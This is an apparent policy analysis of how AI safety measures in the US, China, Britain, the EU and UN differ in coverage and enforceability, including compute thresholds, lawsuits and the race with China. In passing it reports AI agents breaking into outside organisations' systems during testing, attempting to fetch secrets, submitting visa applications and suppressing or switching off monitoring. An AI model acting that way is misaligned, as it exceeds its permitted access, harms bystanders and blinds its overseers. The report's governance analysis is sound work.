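The accord is the only measure in the table that clearly covers an unreleased agent breaking into another organisation's systems while its developer tests its hacking skills, as happened at Hugging Face. Signatories must ensure that their models do not hack "in unintended ways", whether or not the models have been released. The word "unintended" allows a company to test hacking against a practice target but still rules out an attack on a bystander. The signatories agreed this wording two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the fact that it fits that case is weak evidence that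 it will fit future ones.

The 2023 pledges would not have required the developer to contain the agent, because their testing and reporting duties apply to public releases. The promise to work towards sharing information about dangerous abilities might apply afterwards. The June 2026 framework for early government access does not cover this case either, since it deals with models being prepared for release.

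China's Measures do not apply because the public has no access to the agent. TC260's latest safety framework describes almost exactly this danger, but the framework is only guidance.

In Britain, coverage depends on the victim. Once the cyber bill becomes law, its clause on agents would probably apply if an agent disrupted a water company, but not if it entered a website that hosts software, even if it behaved the same way. The clause also leaves out near misses, such as one Miller describes in which his company's defences stopped one of its own agents from fetching secrets from its live systems.

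No UN text gives a victim's government the right to be told about an incident. In the leaders' appeal of September 2026, the signatories asked for shared incident reports, but they have not yet set up a system for sharing them.

### A public chatbot that gives a forbidden answer

China's Measures apply when a chatbot serving the public in mainland China truthfully describes a protest that censors forbid people to discuss. The provider must stop such output, correct the model and report the matter. If the service operates from abroad, the CAC can have it blocked. The White House texts do not cover this kind of political content, and a US law against it would probably conflict with the First Amendment. AISI does not test for it. The UN's 2024 resolutions put human rights at the centre of AI policy, which if anything favours giving the answer.

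If the chatbot instead explains how to make a nerve agent, Chinese law would almost certainly treat the answer as illegal content, so the provider would again have to act once it found out. But the required tests have no category for chemical weapons, so the model could have passed them all without anyone asking it how to make one.

The American and British efforts address the risk of AI helping with chemical weapons, but only in some companies' products. The 2023 signatories promised to test for such help, but the promise covered only sufficiently advanced models and did not stop them from releasing one that failed. The accord's six companies must monitor chemical threats. AISI tests for the same abilities and tries to get round the safeguards, but only if a developer gives it the model. None of these measures covers a small American or British firm that builds a chatbot on an older model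 and removes the filters. Chinese officials, by contrast, have acted against a company in Jiangsu that only passed questions to other companies' models.

Britain's new cyber bill may not close this gap. Baroness Kidron's amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service. She tabled it to find out whether the bill already covered chatbots, which the text had not made clear to her. Other British laws, notably the Online Safety Act, apply to some chatbots, but that Act concerns illegal content and the protection of children, not the testing of a model's abilities.

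### An open-weight model that crosses a border

Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, and someone in Britain downloads the model, removes its safeguards and runs it at home. The company must file its chatbot in China, but the Measures do not cover the British copy, because it does not serve the mainland public. The company has signed neither White House text. The person in Britain does not break the law by running the model, but may do so by using it for a crime.

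AISI can download and test an open-weight model without anyone's permission, which it cannot do with a closed model. But it cannot get the model withdrawn, and thousands of people may have copies by the time it starts testing.

If a British energy company used the same model and had an incident, officials could, on Smith's reading of the cyber bill, try to question the developer in Hangzhou. They might not be able to tell the Chinese authorities what they learned, because the British government wants to restrict information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries, according to Telecompaper. That would exclude the government best placed to make the developer fix the fault, though the restriction is understandable for details of British infrastructure.

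The result changes if a Chinese company uses the American model. If the company runs a public chatbot on it, the company is responsible for the output as if it had trained the model itself, but if it uses the model only internally, it can rely on the exemption. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies that signed the 2023 pledges in the United States had not said how they would decide whether to publish a model's weights. The accord commits signatories to monitoring their models during deployment, but they cannot monitor copies on other people's computers.

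The UN texts recommend safeguards but do not say who is responsible for a published model. None of the five measures makes anyone responsible for a private copy. A government that wants to limit the risk from private copies has to act before publication. Only the American and British efforts include checks for dangerous abilities at that stage, both with the developer's consent.

### Training compute as the dividing line

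Any law aimed at a few developers needs a way to identify them. The accord doesn't need one because it covers only the companies that signed it, but this approach stops working once a company that did not sign catches up with those that did.

Training compute is the most common measure for deciding which models are covered. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California kept Biden's figure of 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. The main advantage of using compute is that a company can estimate it before training starts, so nobody has to wait for a dangerous model to exist before applying the rules.

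The main objection is the one that Biden's order tried to meet with regular updates: developers keep finding ways to produce capable models with less compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, the total comes to:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek trained V3 with a thirtieth of the computing power set as the American threshold and a third of that set as the European one. In January 2025 it released R1, which it built by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored close to OpenAI's o1 in maths and programming. Weeks earlier, AISI and its American counterpart had tested o1 before its release.

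*s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can get better at maths through extra training that adds almost nothing to its total training compute. The researchers trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition maths. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, the extra training used about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what the original training had used. The solutions came from a stronger model, so the method passes on an ability that someone else has already developed. The researchers then made their model keep working when it would otherwise have stopped, and its score on one competition rose from 50% to 57%. This required no further training, so a count of training operations cannot reflect the gain. Toby Ord, a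 philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using more computation when a model is run weakens rules built around training.

More training compute does not always produce a better model, even among the most advanced ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released that February.

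But compute still matters. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared more than 800 models released between 2022 and 2025, and attributed 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier to training compute. Below the frontier, techniques mattered far more, and a single company could train two models whose efficiency differed by a factor of over 40. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reached a compatible result. It found that much of the historical gain in efficiency came from methods that help large models most, so small models had improved more slowly than people assumed.

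These findings suggest that compute is still a fair guide to who will reach a new ability first, but a poor one to who can reach it a year later. A regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations might well catch the first model that can attack a power grid unaided, but miss an open-weight model, trained with less compute, that can do the same soon afterwards.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028. They expected a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run so far to capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's work manageable, but it can stop covering a model when a rival trains a larger one, even though the first model is as dangerous as before.

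### Capability, revenue and users

A model's measured capability is the criterion closest to what officials fear, and the June 2026 order uses it. But developers must build a model before anyone can measure its capability. At Hugging Face, the damage occurred during the measurement, so a rule that covered models only after they passed a hacking test would have applied too late.

Capability thresholds also need frequent revision. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At five months, the length grows more than fivefold in a year, so test tasks updated only annually will become far too easy. Another problem with the American benchmark is that it is classified. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release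 of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework around it. The risk that developers would train their models on the test questions may justify keeping those questions secret, but it does not justify hiding which kinds of model are covered.

Revenue is much easier to check. California reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which protects start-ups from the paperwork. A test based on the company also covers everything the company does, including internal work on models that have no name yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan defended this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), but they suggested spending on AI research as a better trigger than sales. Revenue can miss well-funded or capable developers. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist,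 had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without a product to sell, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from a very capable model. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds, so a developer can avoid them by staying below either one.

Counting users is a sensible way to decide which services to regulate when the harm grows with the audience. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. China uses similar reasoning but sets no number, asking instead whether a service can sway public opinion. User counts are nearly useless for frontier risk, because OpenAI's prototype had no users outside the company and a model with a single user can still help make a weapon.

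### What evidence would settle the argument

The most direct evidence would be a list of serious incidents and near misses that records the model, developer and stage for each. Researchers could then calculate, for each proposed line, the share of incidents it would have covered in advance and the number of companies without incidents it would have burdened. A line that covered nine out of ten incidents and burdened 15 such companies would clearly be better than one that covered six out of ten and burdened 50.

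The incidents known so far cannot support that comparison. Most involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which searched their own logs and published what they found, so the record may make revenue look like a better test than it is. A smaller developer that never looked would have nothing to report and would appear safe. In Britain, ITPro reported that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, but that total does not show which models the attackers used. If most used small or modified open-weight models, that would count heavily against drawing the line by revenue or by compute.

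Governments could also gather evidence without waiting for incidents. The national institutes could run the same tests of hacking and weapons capabilities on models just above and just below a compute threshold, starting with open-weight models, which they can test without anyone's permission. If models below the threshold regularly matched those above it within a year, lawmakers would have good reason to treat compute only as an early warning and base companies' duties on what their models can do. If catching up took two or three years, compute would be a cruder measure than capability but good enough for most purposes, and much cheaper to apply.

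## What happens when a company does not comply?

A company that breaks a promise to the White House usually breaks no law, but China can shut down a chatbot that a company opens to the public without approval. The table compares the measures by the four parts of enforceability, which are duty, checking, sanction and reach. For comparison, the last four rows show rules, and one plan for rules, that other governments have written for developers of advanced models.

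| Measure | Legal duty | Who can check | Sanction | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | An auditor the company hires | Embarrassment, or a deception case | Six signatories |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes | The CAC, by tests and inspections | No approval, warnings, removal, fines under other laws | Services for the mainland public; blocking for foreign ones |
| Testing by AISI | None | AISI, if the company agrees | None | Developers that cooperate |
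| UN resolutions | None for companies | Nobody | None | States, as advice |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal from the market | Anyone who supplies a model in the EU |
| California's law | Yes | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Large developers with users in the state |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | From January 2027 | The attorney general; in Illinois also outside auditors | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Large developers with users in the state |
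| Australia's plan | Not yet | A new regulator | "Significant penalties", with no amount | Frontier companies operating in Australia |

Britain's row is nearly empty, although AISI is probably better at testing models than most of the authorities in the table. An American attorney general can sue a developer but has few staff who could examine its model. China's fines look modest, but its main sanction is that officials can block a chatbot's launch until they are satisfied. The accord's entry may also look odd, since nobody is legally required to keep the accord.

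### How a promise gains legal force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. Under its long-standing test, a company deceives people if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

Suppose a signatory of the accord tells customers that an outside auditor has checked its internal controls, but it never hired one. Because a business choosing between chatbots could well have relied on that claim, the FTC could seek an order forbidding the company to repeat it. The agency normally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but a company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. Vague promises are much harder to enforce, so companies have a reason to keep their pledges vague.

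Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and face a penalty if they fail to follow it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Companies still write their own frameworks, as they do under the Seoul commitments, but ignoring them now carries a legal risk in California.

A government can also demand promises in return for something a company needs. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. He signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee that reviews each model, according to a POLITICO report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

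### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official said the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A person with knowledge of the inquiry told the New York Times that the FTC had taken its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the newspaper's report in The Indian Express. The attack therefore cannot have been the original reason for the investigation, but the same person expected investigators to look at rogue AI systems as well.

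Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to 50 pages and covered security failures, privacy, safeguards and promotional material. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reported that the agency has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The demand for promotional material suggests a deception case, in which investigators would compare what a company told customers with what it knew.

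In an unfairness case, the FTC would not need to prove that a company made a false claim. It would have to show that a practice was likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh the harm. Careless testing might qualify. But the known victims of the summer's break-ins were mostly organisations, not people who had bought a chatbot, so an unfairness case looks harder to win.

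Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. He also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to keep America ahead in AI, and these aims may conflict. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violation.

### Contracts, exports and an order without a penalty

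The US government can also pressure companies as a customer. An agency can make safety tests a condition of a contract, and under the False Claims Act a supplier that lies about meeting the condition can owe three times the government's losses. This pressure works only on companies that want government business, and officials can use it for purposes other than safety. In March 2026, for example, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits that Anthropic wanted to keep on military use of its models.

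Export controls have a wider effect, as the restriction on Fable 5 showed. They are in some ways worse for a company than a strict law, because without a safety standard the company cannot know in advance what would satisfy the officials.

In October the administration announced an incident-reporting requirement for AI companies but no penalty for breaking it. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form during testing. Officials processed none of them. The Super Intelligence Force then declared that all AI companies must report such incidents and fix their causes, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts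 work with a 120-day clock*, but did not specify how it would enforce the requirement. Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents, so the administration would probably have to rely on contracts, export letters or consumer law to act against a company that did not report.

### What the frontier laws require

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Providers must document their models, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models for weaknesses, protect them from cyber attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

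The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office begins by demanding information, and the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market.

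New York and Illinois have copied California's compute and revenue thresholds for their heaviest duties.

- **California**, since 1 January 2026: large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.
- **New York**, from 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act requires a safety framework too, but shortens the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours.
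- **Illinois**, from 1 January 2027: the deadline is also 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 2028, an independent auditor must check compliance every year, a requirement that neither California nor New York has.

Only the state attorney general can seek these penalties. The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A victim of a rogue agent would therefore have to claim damages under another law.

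Australia's plan of 10 November 2026 would combine most of these duties. Besides the security controls and independent evaluations, frontier companies would have to manage serious risks, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The country's AI Safety Institute would give the new regulator technical help. Piper Alderman notes that ministers have not set a start date or the size of the penalties, or decided whether directors would be personally liable.

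### A large fine and a small one

For a breach of the rules on general-purpose models, the Commission can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum would be:

0.03 × $40 billion = $1.2 billion

A first violation in any of the three states would cost the same company at most $1 million, or 1/1,200 as much. If its sales were spread evenly over the year, the company would take in $1 million in about 13 minutes and $1.2 billion in about 11 days. State penalties apply to each violation, so they can add up, but the company would have to break the law very often before they had a significant effect on its finances.

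An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set much higher penalties, up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. The version he signed a year later has the $1 million limit and does not require audits.

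These fines are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. It has not yet fined anyone under these rules. The state laws can still be useful despite their small fines, because a company may care more about a court order to change how it tests models than about the money.

### The limits of binding law

Officials can't punish a breach they don't know about. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

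Enforcement also depends on people who can understand the reports. In California and Illinois, the reports go to emergency management agencies, which usually deal with fires and floods. The EU's AI Office can consult a panel of 60 scientists, and Illinois will rely on auditors who must have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts of interest. Using auditors is a sensible way to get skills the state lacks, but few people know how to audit a frontier developer, and many of those who do will have worked for one or hope to.

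The EU's AI Act may not apply to a model still in testing. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If courts accept the official's reading, a company could test a dangerous model carelessly without breaking the Act, as long as the model never got out. If they accept the lawyers' reading instead, the largest fine in the table would not apply to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

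Enforcement is also difficult against companies based abroad. As written, each state law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, including practically every major developer in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But collecting a penalty from a company in Hangzhou with no American office or bank account would be hard. The EU partly addresses this problem by requiring most foreign providers to appoint a representative in the EU. Arab48 reported that the AI Office's August requests also went to Chinese firms. A government's strongest threat against a foreign company is to shut it out of the market. That works on a company with many local customers, but shutting the company out would not stop its agents from breaking into computers in that market.

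A developer that publishes a systemic-risk model under an open licence still has duties under the AI Act, and the Commission could fine it for breaching them. The fine might deter other developers, but it would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

In China, enforcement depends heavily on officials' discretion. They can overlook a breach by a company the state wants to succeed, and outsiders would probably never know, because the CAC rarely gives details of its penalties. The Fable 5 letter shows that American officials can act with similar discretion. An American company can challenge such a letter more openly, though Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

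### What followed the incidents of 2026

California made the most direct legal response to the attack on Hugging Face. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation, subpoenaed OpenAI and sued it on 16 November. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

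News reports describe claims under the state's older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition, not its new frontier law. One likely reason is that the frontier law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to evade monitoring can count too, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but it may have met none of these conditions.

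The unfair competition law has a much lower penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta cites 80 known incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. If it counted a million customers who saw a misleading safety claim, the total would be $2.5 billion. California courts have counted this way before. Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants because the courts counted individual brochures and other communications. OpenAI could therefore owe more under an old consumer law than under the new law on frontier AI, if Bonta can prove the deception.

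OpenAI objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Bonta has announced no similar suit against Anthropic, whose models broke into three organisations, but Anthropic's failures do not show that OpenAI tested its own models carefully. Bonta's complaint also relies on OpenAI's publications, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Other companies may therefore conclude that publishing less is safer.

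Eight other states had sued OpenAI on 14 October, mainly over harm to children and other vulnerable users of ChatGPT. They also cited the cyber incidents, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reported that one of their demands would bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. This ban would restrict the company more than any of the frontier laws, but a judge would first have to accept that consumer or nuisance law allows it.

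In Europe, the AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. It found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The Commission was planning to open formal proceedings in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but officially it had only sent requests. As of early December, none of these American or European actions had led to a fine or a judgment.

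Customers do not seem to have punished the companies much either. In October, Anthropic's public filing for a share sale showed that more than 1,900 customers had each paid it at least $1 million over the past year, nearly double the number in April. The Wall Street Journal reported that the sale could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable. Some of that growth came before Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July, and the figures do not show how many customers left or stayed away.

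In some cases, the companies limited or delayed releases voluntarily. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, before the break-ins became public. OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model at the end of September over safety concerns, Keith reported. For a large company, a delay of a few weeks can cost more than a $1 million fine. But because OpenAI chose to delay, it can also decide when the model is safe enough to release.

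## Would binding rules cost a country its lead in AI?

Opponents of binding rules argue that a country that restrains its AI companies will fall behind one that does not. President Trump told reporters in Ireland in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but did not describe any. Sriram Krishnan, who was leaving his post as a White House AI adviser, had argued in July that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken America's lead over China, according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). David Sacks put that lead at only six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

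The argument needs three premises:

1. Binding rules slow AI developers down.
2. Developers in rival countries would not slow down as much.
3. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Each is also a matter of degree, because a rule that delays a developer by two weeks is much easier to justify than one that delays it by two years.

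### Calls for rules from inside the industry

Some of the people binding rules would restrain now want them. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called for slower progress. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*.

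Three days later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly controlled agents might do. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

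On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside each company, and limit the speed of development. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A government agency could also block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety research.

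Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he accepts much of the argument from competition, but he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to accept some delay without losing its lead.

### How much do rules slow developers?

Few estimates of compliance costs cover frontier models. In 2021 the European Commission expected its planned rules to add €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4%, to the cost of a typical high-risk AI system worth about €170,000. But it was considering products such as software for screening job applicants.

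Paperwork is unlikely to slow a large frontier developer much. Suppose a company employs 50 people, at $400,000 a year each, to write safety frameworks, run the required tests and file reports. The team would cost $20 million a year, or 0.05% of annual revenue of $40 billion. The same team would cost 4% of annual revenue of $500 million, so rules of this kind are a greater burden for smaller companies.

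Existing American laws have mostly required companies to write down and publish what the leading ones already did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law that is separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that a company can satisfy the law with one document and run itself by another. If he is right, the law achieves little, though it also puts little burden on companies.

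A compulsory wait could delay a developer much more. If a developer produced two generations of models a year and each 90-day wait delayed it in full, it would lose about six months a year. A seven-month lead over a rival that did not slow down would then last about 14 months. This is the worst case, because engineers could continue with older models during the wait. But it shows that the first premise is far more plausible for limits on development than for duties to publish and report.

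China has had binding rules on public chatbots since August 2023, and they have not stopped its developers from getting closer to the frontier. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months.

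China's record does not show that binding rules are harmless, because the Interim Measures exempt research and officials had softened the draft considerably before the final version took effect. The exemption probably matters more, since even the strict draft would have done little to slow laboratories if it had left research alone. The record is therefore good evidence that a country can check AI services offered to the public without falling far behind, but it provides very little evidence about rules on training.

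Chinese developers might have caught up faster without the rules, but the United States and China differ much more in other ways. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to figures in Caixin Global (2026).

Better data could settle the first premise. If the CAC published the date of each application and approval, researchers could see how long companies waited to launch. For rules on training, they could compare how long developers just above and just below a legal threshold take to build a new model, before and after a law takes effect. They will be able to do this for the New York and Illinois laws from January 2027, though both laws are fairly mild.

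### Would China slow down too?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. A study reported by Caixin Global instead found the two countries close to parity. In August, a joint British and American test found the Chinese model Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on cyber tasks, according to The Decoder.

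The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that part of the disagreement comes from the method. Companies release models months apart, and two models rarely get the same score. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scored 146 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, or three months if measured from the July model, which it trails. If American progress was steady between January and July, the true gap is about five and a half months. The American lead is only about seven months, so an error of a few months matters.

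How China would respond to an American slowdown depends on why its developers are so close behind American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* draws on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half months of that by distillation, or training on the answers of American models. ChinaTalk thinks the total gain from following is somewhat larger, because Chinese developers can also buy training data cheaply once it is no longer new and adopt methods that American companies have already tested.

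These figures allow a rough calculation of what a limit on American computing power would cost. A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If the gain from distillation stayed the same:

- at 16 times China's computing power, the lead is 4 × 3.25 − 6.5 = 6.5 months
- at 8 times, it is 3 × 3.25 − 6.5 = 3.25 months
- at 4 times, it is 2 × 3.25 − 6.5 = 0

American companies could therefore give up half their computing power and keep a lead, but would lose it if they gave up three-quarters. The calculation is probably a little too pessimistic, because Chinese developers would learn less from a slower-moving leader.

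Release delays, by contrast, might hardly change the gap between American and Chinese developers. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from through distillation. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. This is persuasive for release delays, but the estimate of how much China gains from distillation is based on little evidence.

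American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. If the protections work, China's models should fall further behind, but later American delays would slow those models less. The protections are weakest for programming, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes.

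The other way to hold China back is to restrict its access to chips. Trump's officials oppose binding rules for American developers but have freely used such rules to control chips. Their November limits on China's remote access to chips apply to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Amodei also wants tighter chip controls. Neither chips nor distillation would matter much if China could steal the models themselves. Wiblin thinks it may already be doing so, and suggests a law that would make companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. Such a law could protect American developers' lead even if it slowed them down.

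Neither the United States nor China has offered to match the other's restraint. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed regulation that would "control and stifle" AI. Business Standard quoted him as opposing "robust" regulation, but Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported the word as "globalist", which would leave more room for a domestic law. Xi Jinping had called in the summer for more laws on AI, but the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

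A column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, describes a mathematical model of the choice between pausing and racing, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It has four possible outcomes: both rivals pause, both race, both want to pause but distrust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The outcome depends on the gap between the rivals, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control and doubts about whether the prize exists. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. If that holds in practice, showing Beijing the evidence from the summer's incidents could do more to bring about a joint slowdown than another export control.

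Some people who want a slowdown doubt that the United States can manage it alone. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause and seek an agreement with China, and to resume as slowly as it can if China insists on racing.

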